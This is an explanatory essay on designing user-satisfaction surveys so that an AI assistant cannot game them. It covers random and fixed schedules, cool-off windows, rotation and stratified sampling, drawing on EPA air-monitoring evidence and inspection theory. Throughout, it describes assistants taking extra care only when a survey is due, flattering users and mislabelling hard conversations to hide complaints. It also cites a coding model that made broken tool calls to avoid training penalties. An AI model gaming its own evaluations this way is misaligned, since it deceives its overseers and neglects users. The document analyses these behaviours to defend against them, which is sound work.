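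With a random delay, the scheduler might pick a waiting time when the session opens and show the survey when that time is up, whatever the assistant is doing. The assistant then can't control when the survey appears. How well it can predict the timing depends on how the scheduler picks the delay. Paxson points out that a delay with an upper limit becomes predictable as the limit approaches. If a survey is certain to appear at a random moment within an hour, its chance of appearing in the next minute is 1 in 60 at the start, but 1 in 5 if it hasn't appeared after 55 minutes. Exponential delays do not have this problem, though they occasionally produce a very long wait.

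Surveys sent at random clock times are also more likely to reach users in long conversations. When surveys are rare, a two-hour session is about 24 times as likely to get one as a five-minute session, so an assistant could raise the score by drawing out pleasant conversations. To measure satisfaction per conversation, an analyst has to give longer sessions proportionally less weight. Starting the delay when the task ends avoids this bias towards long sessions, but the assistant then decides when the delay begins. Müller and Sedley warn that people who answer long after an experience may remember it poorly, and that what they did in between can affect their answers.

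For a chat assistant, the best approach is probably to randomly select which users to survey and on which days, well in advance, provided that the assistant cannot see the selection. The assistant cannot change what counts as a user or a day, and any scheduled survey that fails to appear can be detected.

### How many answers are enough?

With random selection, the usual margin of error is a fair guide to how far the score may be from the truth. If a share q of n answers is favourable, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). It is widest when q is one half, where it equals 0.98/√n. Solving for n gives

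- for 5 points, (0.98 / 0.05)² ≈ 384 answers
- for 3 points, (0.98 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,067 answers.

Müller and Sedley round these to about 400 and 1,000, which are Google's usual targets. If a flat 5% of conversations were surveyed and everyone answered, reaching those targets would take 8,000 and 20,000 conversations. For a given sample size, the total number of conversations hardly affects the margin of error. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred well.

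Tracking changes takes more answers than measuring a single score. The margin of error for the difference between two weekly scores is about 1.4 times as wide as for either score alone, so with 400 answers a week, a change of less than 7 points could easily be chance. Shrinking the margin to just under 0.6 points, the size of the rise in the earlier Kuaishou illustration, would take nearly 60,000 answers in each group. All these figures assume independent answers, and several answers from the same person provide less information than the same number from different people.

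### Flattery in every interaction

A random sample reflects all conversations, including any flattery in them. If an assistant learns to praise every user's plans and satisfaction rises from 60% to 70% across all conversations, a random survey will correctly show 70%, even though the users may be no better off. When Meta's chatbot was trained to earn heart reactions, it got more of them, but its helpfulness score fell. A random survey of its conversations would not have distinguished users who got good help from those who only enjoyed the cheerful tone.

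Surveys at the end of a conversation are especially vulnerable to timing manipulation, because a warm closing message can influence every answer. A Poisson schedule, which places surveys at random times, would reach some users before that message, but it would not help if the assistant flattered them from the start.

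## Should the system be able to predict the next survey?

A company can fix a survey schedule in advance without revealing it to the system being scored. For example, it can draw a list of survey dates at random in January and keep the list hidden from the assistant. The assistant may also know about a survey that nobody scheduled in advance, for instance if a scheduler draws a random number at the start of each session to decide whether to run one and writes the result into a profile that the assistant can read. Fixing a schedule prevents people from adjusting it later to improve the score, and hiding it prevents the system from behaving well only when a survey is due.

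### One session in ten, or all of them

Suppose one scheduler surveys a user after every tenth session, and another gives each session an independent 10% chance of a survey. Suppose also that 60% of sessions normally satisfy the user, that extra care raises this to 80%, and that each satisfied answer earns the assistant a reward of 1. Under the fixed schedule, an assistant that can count sessions gains 0.2 on average from taking extra care in the tenth session and nothing from taking it in the other nine. Under the random schedule, it gains 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 on average from taking extra care in any session.

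The total incentive over ten sessions is 0.2 in both cases, but the random draw spreads it across more sessions. This matters if something discourages extra care, such as a training penalty for long replies.

| Cost of extra care per session | Every tenth session: score (truth) | Independent 10% chance: score (truth) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 80% (62%) | 80% (80%) |
| Between 0.02 and 0.2 | 80% (62%) | 60% (60%) |
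| Above 0.2 | 60% (60%) | 60% (60%) |

The random draw makes the score accurate in every row, but it doesn't guarantee a good assistant. In the middle row, it produces no extra care, while the predictable schedule produces some in one session out of ten. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, cite a related result by Edward Lazear, that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. But a company that wants to know how satisfied its users are will find an accurate score of 60% more useful than a score of 80% when the true figure is 62%.

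The example assumes that the assistant can count sessions. If it sees only the current conversation, and nothing there reveals the count, it can't predict a survey after every tenth session any better than one timed at random. Whether the system can predict the next survey therefore depends on what it can see as well as on the schedule.

### A published monitoring calendar

Some of the best evidence of what happens when people know the measurement dates comes from US air pollution monitoring. Many monitors for particulate matter (tiny particles in the air) draw air through a filter that a technician must collect, so the EPA allows many sites to run only one day in six. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for running every day. For years the EPA published each year's dates in advance on its website.

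Zou used a NASA satellite to check pollution on the other five days. The satellite estimates particle pollution from how much sunlight the particles block, and it passes over at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the monitor below is running. Between 2001 and 2013, particle levels around 1,193 monitoring sites were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when the county's fine-particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the standard.

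Hardly anything except the monitoring calendar repeats every six days, so weather and traffic are unlikely explanations. Zou also found no gap around sites that monitored every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured other hazardous pollutants with no legal standard to meet.

The most convincing check used 490 cases in which a site stopped monitoring. The national calendar continued, so Zou could tell which days the site would have monitored. The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was about 2.1% while the sites operated and disappeared after they closed. Pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on the others, although the estimates are less precise in Zou's more flexible models. This suggests that people had been reducing pollution on monitored days, not shifting it to the days in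 between.

Local governments may have contributed to the pollution gap. When they expect unhealthy air, they issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and use less energy. Zou examined 6,232 such warnings from 2004 to 2013 and found that a warning was about 10% more likely to start on a monitored day. The chance on any given day was only about 1%, so the monitoring schedule influenced roughly 100 warnings in total. That is too few to explain the whole gap, but it is fairly direct evidence that officials responded to the schedule. The warnings may have done some good on the days they covered, but equally dirty days without monitoring were less likely to get one.

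The ability to adjust also seems to matter. Large gaps were more common in counties where wood-product manufacturing accounted for a high share of employment. Those plants ran at only about 60% of capacity, which left room to move production between days. Doing this would be very expensive for a coal power plant that runs around the clock. An AI assistant is more like the wood plant, because it can very easily behave differently from one session to the next.

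### The Inspector General's evaluation

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) looked for the same problem in more recent data, from 2014 to 2020. It compared estimates of fine-particle pollution near 1,187 sites on days when the monitors were running and days when they were not. Pollution was about 4% higher when daily sites were offline and about 9% higher when one-in-three-day sites were offline. The results for one-in-six-day sites were inconclusive.

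The calendar cannot explain the 4% gap at daily sites, which have no scheduled days off. Agencies could produce such a gap by shutting down monitors when they expect dirty air, but innocent breakdowns could also produce it. The calendar is a more plausible explanation at intermittent sites. In a separate site-by-site analysis, 151 of 423 intermittent sites (35.7%) had significantly worse air when offline, compared with 22 of 609 daily sites (3.6%). At some other sites, the air was cleaner when the monitor was off.

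These differences could affect whether an area passes. Of the 173 sites with worse air during offline periods, 31 (18%) meet the current annual standard but would fail it if the gap were included. Those 31 are about 3.5% of the 877 sites in this part of the analysis.

The EPA Office of Inspector General emphasises that its statistics do not show malicious behaviour at any specific site. The EPA's air office replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share them. The pollution estimates combine satellite measurements with readings from ground monitors, so they may be less accurate on days when the local monitor is off, which could explain part of the gap. Zou, whose satellite data did not use ground readings, found a gap of less than 0.3% at one-in-three-day sites, too small to distinguish from zero. The two analyses cover different years and use different methods,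 so their results do not directly contradict each other, but the 9% figure should be treated with some caution.

The Inspector General advised the EPA to give the calendar only to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and to discourage them from sharing it. The EPA agreed, and in December 2024 committed to stop posting future calendars. This may help less than it seems to, because the local agencies still have the dates and are part of the governments that face penalties when an area fails. Anyone who learns one date in a regular six-day cycle can also work out the rest.

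Random dates would be harder to guess, but technicians need notice to visit the sites. Zou considers drawing up a random calendar at the start of each year but doubts it would stay hidden from local polluters, because local governments appear to coordinate with them. An AI company can run survey software without advance notice, so it can keep each draw secret until it shows the question.

Random dates also don't help if the party being measured can watch the measurement as it happens. The Inspector General describes how Texas gave a company air readings every five minutes. According to a press report, the company allegedly used them to change its emissions and reduce the pollution detected at a nearby monitor. An assistant that can tell that a survey is scheduled for the current session is in a similar position.

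### When are random inspections best?

Varas and colleagues study a regulator who inspects a firm to find out whether its quality is high or low. Quality changes from time to time, at a rate that depends on λ, and effort makes high quality more likely. The firm discounts future earnings at a rate r, and effort has a marginal cost of k. Each inspection makes the firm's quality public, which affects its reputation and therefore its earnings. The firm will make full effort throughout if, at every time t before the next inspection at time T,

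E[e^(−(r + λ)(T − t))] ≥ q, where q = k(r + λ)/λ.

The left side measures how strongly the next inspection motivates the firm now. It is close to 1 when the inspection is imminent and falls toward 0 the further away it is. A later inspection motivates the firm less because the firm discounts the future and because quality may change again before the inspector arrives.

Suppose r + λ is 1 per month and q is 0.5. If inspections are regular, the firm's motivation is weakest just after each inspection, so the gap between inspections can be at most ln 2, or 0.69 months (about 21 days). If they are random with a constant hazard rate, as in a Poisson process, the left side is always m/(m + 1), where m is the average number of inspections per month. It reaches 0.5 when m = 1. An average of one random inspection a month is therefore enough to motivate the firm, which is about 30% fewer inspections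 than a regular schedule needs. Regular inspections are less efficient because they give the firm more incentive than it needs shortly before each one.

Varas and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when the regulator mainly wants information, for instance to help parents choose between schools. Quality tends to persist, so a second inspection soon after the first reveals little. Random timing sometimes puts two inspections close together, which regular reviews avoid.

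If both incentives and information matter, the best policy can combine the two approaches. After each inspection the firm gets what Varas and colleagues call a "holiday", a fixed period with no inspections. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times, at a constant rate. In the example above, a holiday of 0.3 months (about nine days) would require the regulator to inspect 35% of firms as soon as it ended and the others at an average rate of one a month. The holiday does not reduce effort, because a firm that slacks during it could have low quality when the inspector next arrives.

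Satisfaction surveys mainly collect information, but this does not necessarily favour a regular schedule, because the information is useful only if the system has not prepared for the survey. A firm in Varas and colleagues' model cannot raise its quality instantly, whereas an assistant can give a careless answer in one conversation and a careful one in the next. Varas and colleagues also consider a limiting case in which quality changes very quickly and each inspection costs very little, and there the best policy is purely random, with no holiday. That case is closer to a survey about a single conversation.

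The best timing also depends on what effort achieves. In some jobs, such as a start-up's search for a breakthrough, effort brings success sooner, and success ends the job. Someone who slacks is therefore likely to still be there at the next inspection, so a fixed date deters slacking effectively. In other jobs, such as running a nuclear plant safely, effort prevents breakdowns. Slacking may cause an accident that ends the job before a distant inspection, so random timing works better because an inspection could come early. If effort does not affect how long the job lasts, and every inspection reveals all past slacking, regular and random inspections can motivate a worker at the same cost.

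Random timing is therefore not always an advantage. If neglect leaves permanent evidence, a worker has a reason to avoid it even when the inspection date is public. Random timing helps when the worker can hide past neglect with a late burst of effort, as a student does by cramming for an exam.

Most conversations with an assistant seem closer to the cases that favour random timing. A frustrated user may leave before a survey appears, and a few helpful replies at the end may outweigh earlier failures in the user's mind. A coding agent on a long project is a partial exception, because its early mistakes may remain in the program. A survey at a known milestone could still detect those mistakes if the user has noticed them.

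### Which assumptions hold for a trained model?

The firm in these models knows the inspection policy and works out its best response, but a trained AI model needn't do either. Cursor's Composer could have learned to issue broken tool calls without understanding the rule that made them advantageous. A model could also learn to take more care before surveys if something in its input, such as a session number, regularly distinguished sessions with surveys from those without. A model that reasons about its graders could skip this trial and error and act on a description of the schedule.

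The assumption that an agent gains by reducing effort is less certain to hold for a model than for a firm, which saves money by slacking. A model doesn't get tired, and if survey answers are its only source of reward, it has no reason to behave worse in sessions without surveys. It might carry over the habits it learned in surveyed sessions. The danger arises when training also rewards something that conflicts with satisfaction, such as shorter replies or lower computing costs, because the model can then pursue that goal when it expects no survey.

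Training may also differ from the theory in how it links actions to later rewards. The firm makes an effort today partly because an inspector may arrive next month. But if training credits a survey answer only to the session just before it, it does not reward a model for helping a user whose next survey is a month away. Only the chance of a survey in the current session would then affect the model's behaviour, and the reason a holiday is harmless in the theory would no longer apply.

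All these incentives are weaker if the company does not train on the answers, as with the Claude Code survey described in Anthropic's *Data policies*. Even if Claude could predict such a survey perfectly, it would earn no training reward from it, though people could still favour a version of the model that happened to score well.

Publishing the probability of a survey does much less harm than publishing the schedule itself. An assistant that knows every session has a 5% chance of a survey still can't tell which sessions will get one. The results of the random draws, and any key that generates them, need to stay secret.

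### The safe window after a survey

A cool-off period between surveys of the same user makes even a random schedule partly predictable. If a user answered a survey yesterday and the cool-off period is a month, an assistant with access to both facts can infer that today's session won't be surveyed.

Suppose a user has one session a day. After each survey there are 30 sessions without one, and then each session has a 5% chance until the next survey. The wait after the cool-off period averages 20 sessions, so a full cycle takes 50 sessions on average, and 30 of them are safe. In general, if the cool-off period lasts C sessions and each later session has a chance p of a survey, the safe share is

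C / (C + 1/p).

| Chance of a survey after the cool-off period | Share of sessions that are safe (C = 30) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 86% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 1% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

If the assistant took extra care only outside the safe window, surveys on the 5% schedule would show 80% satisfaction, while the true figure would be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%. The window matters much less when surveys are rare, because most sessions fall outside it. A cool-off period is also less necessary then, since few users would get two surveys close together by chance.

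The simplest remedy is to hide each user's survey history from the assistant. If the assistant cannot tell where a user is in the cycle, every session appears to have the same average chance of a survey, 1 in 50 in this example, and the assistant has no reason to treat some sessions differently.

Hiding the history completely can be hard, though. A user may mention the survey in conversation, or an assistant with long-term memory may save a note about it. If the question appears inside the chat, the assistant may be able to read it, which would reveal that the window has just opened. Showing the question in a separate part of the interface avoids this. A new account is also a clue, because someone who has never had a survey cannot be in a cool-off period.

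A company can test for such leaks by training a separate model to predict which sessions will get a survey, using only what the assistant can see. If the predictions are better than chance, the assistant could in principle make them too. A failure to beat chance is weaker evidence that there are no leaks, since a more capable model might find a pattern this one missed.

Varying the length of the cool-off period hides when the window ends, but the assistant can still predict that the first few sessions after a survey won't be surveyed. It is better to lower the chance of a survey during the window without reducing it to zero. If the chance falls from 5% to 0.5% for 30 sessions, about 14% of users will get another survey in that time, compared with 79% if it stays at 5%. The assistant's incentive to take care during the window is still only a tenth as strong as it is outside it. But because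 some of those sessions are surveyed, a score weighted by selection chances will reflect neglect of users in the window, though less precisely.

Surveys could also ask about more than the latest session. With a question such as "How helpful has the assistant been this month?", sessions during the window count towards a later answer. This gives the assistant a reason to take care in the window only if training credits the answer to all the sessions it covers. The question also relies on the user's memory, and a user who had one good session yesterday may forget two poor ones from three weeks ago.

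Whichever remedy a company chooses, it can adapt Zou's method to check the result. In place of Zou's satellite data, it needs a measure of quality that it records in every session, such as how often the user has to repeat a request. It could then compare the last session of the cool-off period with the first session after it, across many users. Users have no particular reason to behave differently between session 30 and session 31, so a sudden improvement would suggest that the assistant was responding to the schedule. The comparison requires records of when each user last had a survey, and the assistant must not be able to read them.

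## How do rotation and stratification spread surveys fairly?

Giving every session the same chance of a survey does not give every user the same chance. Suppose a scheduler surveys a fraction r of each day's active users. Someone who is active on n days misses every draw with probability (1 − r)^n, so the chance of getting at least one survey is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

If users have a 1% chance of being surveyed on each day they visit, someone who visits once in a month has a 1% chance of a survey that month, and someone who visits on 20 days has an 18% chance. Rotation evens this out by giving users turns. Stratification deliberately makes the chances unequal so that the sample includes enough rare but important interactions.

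### Users or interactions?

Suppose a product has 80 light users, who visit once a month and are satisfied half the time, and 20 heavy users, who visit 20 times a month and are satisfied 80% of the time. A random sample of users gives a score of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%. A random sample of visits gives 75%, because 360 of the 480 visits go well. A company should probably sample users if it wants to know whether people will keep using its product, but it should sample visits if it wants to know which tasks go wrong.

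Anthropic's products use both sessions and people as units. The survey rate in Claude Code applies to sessions, so a programmer who opens ten a day will see the question more often than one who opens ten a month. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a different tool, which lets a company's administrators survey their staff about how they use Claude. Each person sees a given survey once, however much they use Claude. The survey appears at a natural break, such as after Claude finishes a reply, so Claude may still have some influence over the timing.

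The choice of unit also affects how a system could raise its score. If the unit is the visit, the score rises when satisfied users come back more often, or when an assistant splits a successful task in two. Neither raises the score if each user counts once, but the score then still rises when dissatisfied users leave. If 56 of 100 users are satisfied and 10 of the other 44 leave, the score rises from 56% to 56/90, or 62%.

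The remedy is a sampling frame that includes people who left recently. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes how LinkedIn emails its general survey to a sample of members who were active in the past 180 days. The email can reach a member who stopped using the site two months ago, whom a survey inside the product would miss.

### Google's weekly groups

Google's Happiness Tracking Surveys, as Müller and Sedley described them in 2014, sample users rather than page views so that someone who visits once in their allotted week is about as likely to get an invitation as someone who visits many times. Google does not invite the same user again for 12 weeks, so it can invite at most a twelfth of a product's users, about 8%, in any one week. For a product with 10,000 users, that is about 830 people, and nearly half would have to respond to reach Google's usual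 target of 400 answers in a week.

The chance of being surveyed is equal only among people who visit that week. A daily user is always there when their turn comes, while someone who visits one week in four will usually miss it. Each weekly score therefore describes that week's visitors. If Google pooled a quarter's answers, the daily user would count about four times as much as the occasional visitor.

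Google's later code for desktop Chrome, from the browser's open-source project Chromium (2023), instead makes a new random draw each time the user does something that could trigger a survey, so frequent users again have a higher chance of being surveyed. The normal cool-off period is 180 days and covers all of Chrome's surveys together. Chrome generally does not survey anyone whose browser profile is less than 30 days old, which excludes people who try it and give up within a month. It also excludes business users, according to the project's overview of the code.

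On ChromeOS, Google's laptop operating system, the code from Chromium (2016) draws once per device in each survey cycle, so a laptop used all day has the same chance of selection as one opened once a week. Google has evidently not settled on one unit of selection, even within the same family of surveys.

Google surveys its software engineers by rotation. The programme has run every quarter since 2018, Lin and Dicker (2024) report in *Measuring Developer Experience with a Longitudinal Survey*. Each quarter, Google surveys a third of eligible engineers and surveys them again three quarters later, according to *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?* (Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2022). A random third of newcomers joins each time. Because the same people answer repeatedly, Google can compare each engineer's answers over time, so a change in who works there is less likely to be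 mistaken for a change in opinion.

The number of groups matters too. With four groups, one would answer every spring and another every autumn, so nobody could separate a difference between the groups from a difference between the seasons. DX's *Measuring Developer Experience at Google*, a newsletter summary of Lin and Dicker's article, explains that three groups avoid this. A group that answers in the first quarter of one year answers next in the fourth quarter, then in the third quarter of the following year. A daily rotation can have the same problem with weekdays. If the cycle lasts 364 days, which is exactly 52 weeks, a user first surveyed on a Monday will always be surveyed on a Monday. A 360-day cycle moves the survey to a different weekday each time.

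### LinkedIn's buckets

LinkedIn runs two kinds of email survey. The general one asks how likely members are to recommend LinkedIn. The others ask about a particular product, such as people search, soon after a member has used it. No member should get a survey within 30 days of their last one, or the same survey within 90 days.

Duan and colleagues explain why LinkedIn could not simply draw members at random each day and skip those in a cool-off period. Heavy users come up for selection more often, so they are more likely to get a survey early and then drop out of the pool, and the sample drifts towards light users.

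Suppose a product has 1,000 heavy users who visit every day and 1,000 light users who visit one day in ten. The scheduler surveys 5% of each day's eligible visitors, with a 90-day cool-off period. On the first day, about 50 heavy users and 5 light users get a survey, so light users supply 9% of the answers if everyone responds. Once the cool-off periods have taken effect, a heavy user gets a survey about every 110 days (the 90-day cool-off plus an average wait of 20 days) and a light user about every 290 days. Light users now supply 27.5% of the answers. If 80% of heavy users and 50% of light users are satisfied, the score falls from 77% to 72% even though no user's opinion has changed.

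The later score is closer to the average over all 2,000 users, which is 65%. But a score that moves for this reason doesn't reliably show whether the product is getting better or worse. Duan and colleagues consider the drift nearly impossible to correct afterwards, because nobody can perfectly predict when members will visit.

Their solution is pre-allocated bucket sampling, which settles the order before anyone visits. It works as follows:

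1. LinkedIn's software puts each member's ID through a hash function, a calculation whose results look random but are always the same for the same input. Each member gets a fixed number between 0 and 100.
2. The software divides this range into equal buckets. There must be many more than 90 of them, and each must hold enough members for one day's sample.
3. On day 1, the general survey goes to the eligible members in bucket 1. On day 2 it goes to bucket 2, and so on around the circle.
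4. Between its turns, a bucket first has a rest from all surveys, then becomes available for the product surveys, and then rests for at least another 30 days before the general survey comes round again.

With 360 buckets, for instance, a member could have one day for the general survey, 30 days of rest, 299 days in the pool for product surveys, and 30 more days of rest. This schedule automatically satisfies the 90-day rule for the general survey. Each day's sample is a new random sample of the membership, so answers are comparable from one day to the next. Heavy users can't use up their turns early by visiting more often.

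National statistical offices have long used a similar idea to spread the work of answering surveys across businesses. *SAMU*, by Ohlsson (1992), describes how Statistics Sweden attaches a permanent random number to every business on its register and uses these numbers to coordinate its samples. *Double control of burden in coordinated samples* traces permanent random numbers to a 1972 paper by Brewer and others.

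As with Google's weekly groups, nothing in the product affects when a user's turn comes, but the turns are predictable. With 360 buckets in a fixed order, a member who gets the general survey today will get the next one in exactly 360 days. An assistant that knew the user's ID and the hash inputs could work out the date without any survey history, so at least one of those inputs has to stay secret. The company could also reshuffle the buckets within each 30-day block every cycle. The gap between two surveys would then vary between 331 and 389 days, still much longer than any cool-off period LinkedIn needs.

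### Surveys after a particular event

Rotation works less well for surveys about things users rarely do. If only a few members in a thousand apply for a job on a given day, one day's bucket may contain hardly any applicants. LinkedIn therefore lets all its product surveys draw on the large middle group of buckets, which changes very little from day to day.

Within that group, Duan and colleagues prefer to sample only from members who are using the product for the first time that month, so that everyone who uses it has the same chance of a survey, whether they use it once or every day. If LinkedIn had instead surveyed a fixed percentage of the members who had used the product the day before, a member's chance of a survey would again have been 1 − (1 − r)^n, where n is the number of days on which the member used it, or roughly nr when r is small. Correcting for this would mean studying each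 member's habits, which Duan and colleagues think would take too many resources.

The drawback is that most surveys go out in the first days of the month. A member who searches for people on half of all days has a 97% chance of making their first search of the month within five days. Among members who search on only about one day in thirty, 24% of those who search at all that month make their first search that early. Early answers therefore come mainly from heavy users and later ones from light users, so a trend within the month means little. A fault on the site in the first few days could also affect a large share of the month's answers. Duan and colleagues would exclude those days if that happened, and they consider the equal chances worth the trouble.

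For an AI assistant that can see the user's history, the design also creates a safe window like the one after a survey, running from the first use in a month until the next month begins. Starting each user's month on a different random date would spread the surveys more evenly and, if the assistant can't see the date, hide where the window begins. The answers would still mostly describe the first use in each period, and a user's tenth request for help with the same program may go differently.

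A member can also qualify for two product surveys at once but should get only one. LinkedIn favours the survey with fewer candidates. If survey A's list has n_a members and survey B's has n_b, a member on both lists gets A with probability n_b / (n_a + n_b). With 900 members on A's list and 100 on B's, that is a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of B. Answers are then weighted in the usual way, by one over the chance of selection, so an answer to A from someone on both lists counts ten times as much as one from someone on A's list alone.

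### Taking extra hard cases

Suppose 95% of an assistant's conversations are routine, and 90% of those satisfy the user. The other 5% are hard, and 40% of those satisfy the user. Overall satisfaction is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%. If the company collects 1,000 answers in proportion to traffic, only 50 will be about hard conversations. The standard error of their satisfaction rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54%.

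This is too imprecise to show whether the assistant is getting worse at hard tasks. If satisfaction with them fell from 40% to 30%, the overall score would drop by half a point, well within its margin of error, so a system could neglect its most difficult users with almost no effect on the score. With 50 answers a month from hard conversations, the company could not distinguish a 10-point fall from chance either.

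Stratification solves this by drawing a set number of answers from each stratum. With 400 hard conversations and 600 routine ones, the standard error for the hard group falls to 2.4 points, and a fall of 10 points between two months would be clear. As with the extra billing surveys earlier, the plain average is now misleading, at about 70%. The correction is simple with strata. As the course notes *Stratified Sampling* show, the overall mean is the weighted average of the stratum means:

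overall mean = Σ (N_h / N) × ȳ_h.

Here N_h is the number of interactions in stratum h, N is the total number, and ȳ_h is the stratum's average answer. In the example this gives 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5% again.

The lecture notes *Optimum Allocation* (2025) give the variance of this estimate. Apart from a correction that is negligible when the company surveys only a small part of its traffic, it is

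variance = Σ (N_h / N)² × S_h² / n_h,

where n_h is the number of answers from the stratum and S_h is their standard deviation. For yes-or-no answers, S_h is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of favourable ones. That is 0.30 for routine conversations and 0.49 for hard ones.

If the company cares only about the overall score, the best split is the Neyman allocation, for which SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a statistics package, gives the formula

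n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_i S_i.

Zuev (2013), in *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation*, states the theorem that this allocation minimises the variance for a given total number of answers. It takes more answers from a stratum that is large or whose users disagree with one another. In the example, N_h S_h is 0.0245 for hard conversations and 0.285 for the rest, so hard conversations should supply 79 of the 1,000 answers.

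| Answers from hard conversations, out of 1,000 | Standard error, hard conversations | Standard error, overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (proportional) | 6.9 points | 0.99 points |
| 79 (Neyman) | 5.5 points | 0.98 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 1.02 points |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 1.17 points |

The Neyman allocation hardly improves on the proportional one here, and it measures the hard conversations poorly. The company would also need to know the standard deviations in advance, although last month's answers would give a good enough estimate. Taking 200 hard conversations looks like a better compromise, since it halves the error for that group and barely reduces the precision of the overall score.

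Chrome's trust and safety surveys do something similar. The code from Chromium (2021) gives each type of event its own survey probability, so that Google can ask more often after rare events. The events include checking saved passwords, clearing the browsing history, and seeing a warning about a dangerous site. A control group of users gets a survey after an ordinary session of at least a minimum length. Before showing a survey, the browser waits until a minimum time has passed and the user has opened a random number of new tabs. If several events are waiting, it picks one at random.

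Oversampling hard conversations also oversamples the people who have them. In a product with 100,000 conversations a month, getting 400 answers from 5,000 hard conversations takes a survey rate of 8%, even if everyone responds. The rate for routine conversations would be about 0.63%. A user with 12 hard conversations would then have a 63% chance of getting at least one survey, compared with 7% for a user with 12 routine ones. With a cool-off period, the users with the most trouble drop out of the pool first, so the hard stratum shifts towards people who seldom have trouble, as LinkedIn's general survey would have shifted towards light users.

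Statistical offices face a related problem when several surveys group businesses differently and some businesses end up in many samples. Statistics Netherlands' *A widely applicable sampling method for spreading the survey burden* proposes rotating the random numbers attached to each business, and its simulations show fewer of these "hotspots". An AI company could combine the two methods by choosing users by rotation, then applying the different survey rates to their conversations during their turn. This needs a lot of traffic, because if a twelfth of users have their turn in a given month, only about 417 of the 5,000 hard conversations are available, and nearly all of them would have to produce an answer to reach 400.

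### When the system can influence the label

Stratification depends on labels that an assistant may be able to influence. Suppose a conversation counts as hard or routine based on a summary the assistant writes at the end. The assistant could describe an angry complaint about lost files as a question about settings. It could also do this unintentionally, if training happened to favour bland summaries.

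Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations are hard, and 300 of those 500 leave the user dissatisfied. If 200 of the 300 are mislabelled as routine, the hard stratum's satisfaction score rises from 40% to 67%, because 200 of its remaining 300 users are satisfied. The routine score falls only from 90% to 88%. A manager who watches the hard conversations most closely would see a large improvement even though users were no more satisfied than before.

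Mislabelling makes the stratification less useful, but it doesn't bias the overall score as long as the company weights the strata by their actual sizes. Every conversation is still in one stratum or the other and still has a known chance of being surveyed, so the weighted score stays at 87.5%.

That protection disappears if the company keeps using old weights. Suppose the assistant labels 500 routine conversations as hard, and 60% of them satisfied the user. These are worse than the average routine conversation but better than the average hard one, so moving them raises the routine score from 90% to 91.7% and the hard score from 40% to 50%. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. With the old weights of 95% and 5%, the overall score rises from 87.5% to 89.6%, even though users are no more satisfied than before.

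Training the assistant on the survey answers can also reward mislabelling. At the survey rates above, a complaint labelled routine is about 13 times less likely than one labelled hard to produce an answer, and therefore a penalty. Cursor's Composer gained in much the same way from broken tool calls, which kept its failures out of its training data. Weighting each answer in training by one over its chance of selection removes this advantage on average. But an answer from a routine conversation would then count about 158 times, which makes the training signal noisy.

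Labels that the assistant can't change are safer. The user's country, language, account type and sign-up date are fixed before the conversation begins. A separate model can also classify the user's opening message before the assistant replies, which is probably the best way to identify hard requests in advance. Labels that come from the conversation itself are weaker. They tend to predict satisfaction best, but they also tend to be the easiest to manipulate, because the assistant strongly influences how long the conversation lasts, whether the task counts as complete and whether the user repeats a request.

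Some labels, such as how active users are, fall in between. When LinkedIn adjusted the results of surveys in its mobile app, the two characteristics that changed the score most in almost every country were how actively members were looking for jobs and how active they were on LinkedIn. Duan and colleagues chose these from more than 20 characteristics. Using the previous month's activity to assign this month's strata would make the label much harder to manipulate, because a product can influence how active its users are now but can't change what they did last month.

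A reliable label does not help if the company uses it to exclude bad experiences. Chrome shows no survey if the previous session ended in a crash, in order to avoid bias, according to a comment in the Chromium code. That is reasonable for a question about, say, privacy settings, since a recent crash could affect the answer. For a question about Chrome as a whole, it removes some of the least satisfied users from the sample, and an update that caused more crashes would remove more of them. It would be better to treat sessions that follow a crash as a separate stratum, with a known chance of a survey and a weight equal to their share of use.

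A company can check for manipulated labels by tracking the sizes of the strata. If hard conversations fall from 5% of traffic to 3% while users' opening messages stay about the same, something other than the users has probably changed. The company can also have a person or a separate model relabel a random sample of conversations. In the example with 200 hidden complaints, about 2% of the conversations labelled routine are actually hard, so checking 300 of them would find about six.

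## Who should decide when a survey appears?

An assistant that labels its own conversations can hide complaints from a survey, and it could do the same through any other part of the process it controls. A company can prevent this by dividing the work among three components. The assistant serves users, a scheduler decides when to survey them, and a recorder stores the answers and a log of every survey that was due.

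The assistant must not be able to read the result of a draw, the key behind it, the user's survey history or the user's past ratings. It must not be able to change the trigger rule, the settings that control it, the list of eligible interactions or the stored answers. Nothing the assistant can see, such as text that loads in the chat just before the question appears, may reveal that a survey is coming.

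The division matters most when survey answers are used to train the assistant, because the assistant can then avoid a penalty by avoiding the survey. For example, if an answer earns a reward between −1 and 1 and a session without a survey earns 0, the assistant can avoid a negative reward by avoiding the survey. Cursor's Composer similarly avoided penalties by making broken tool calls.

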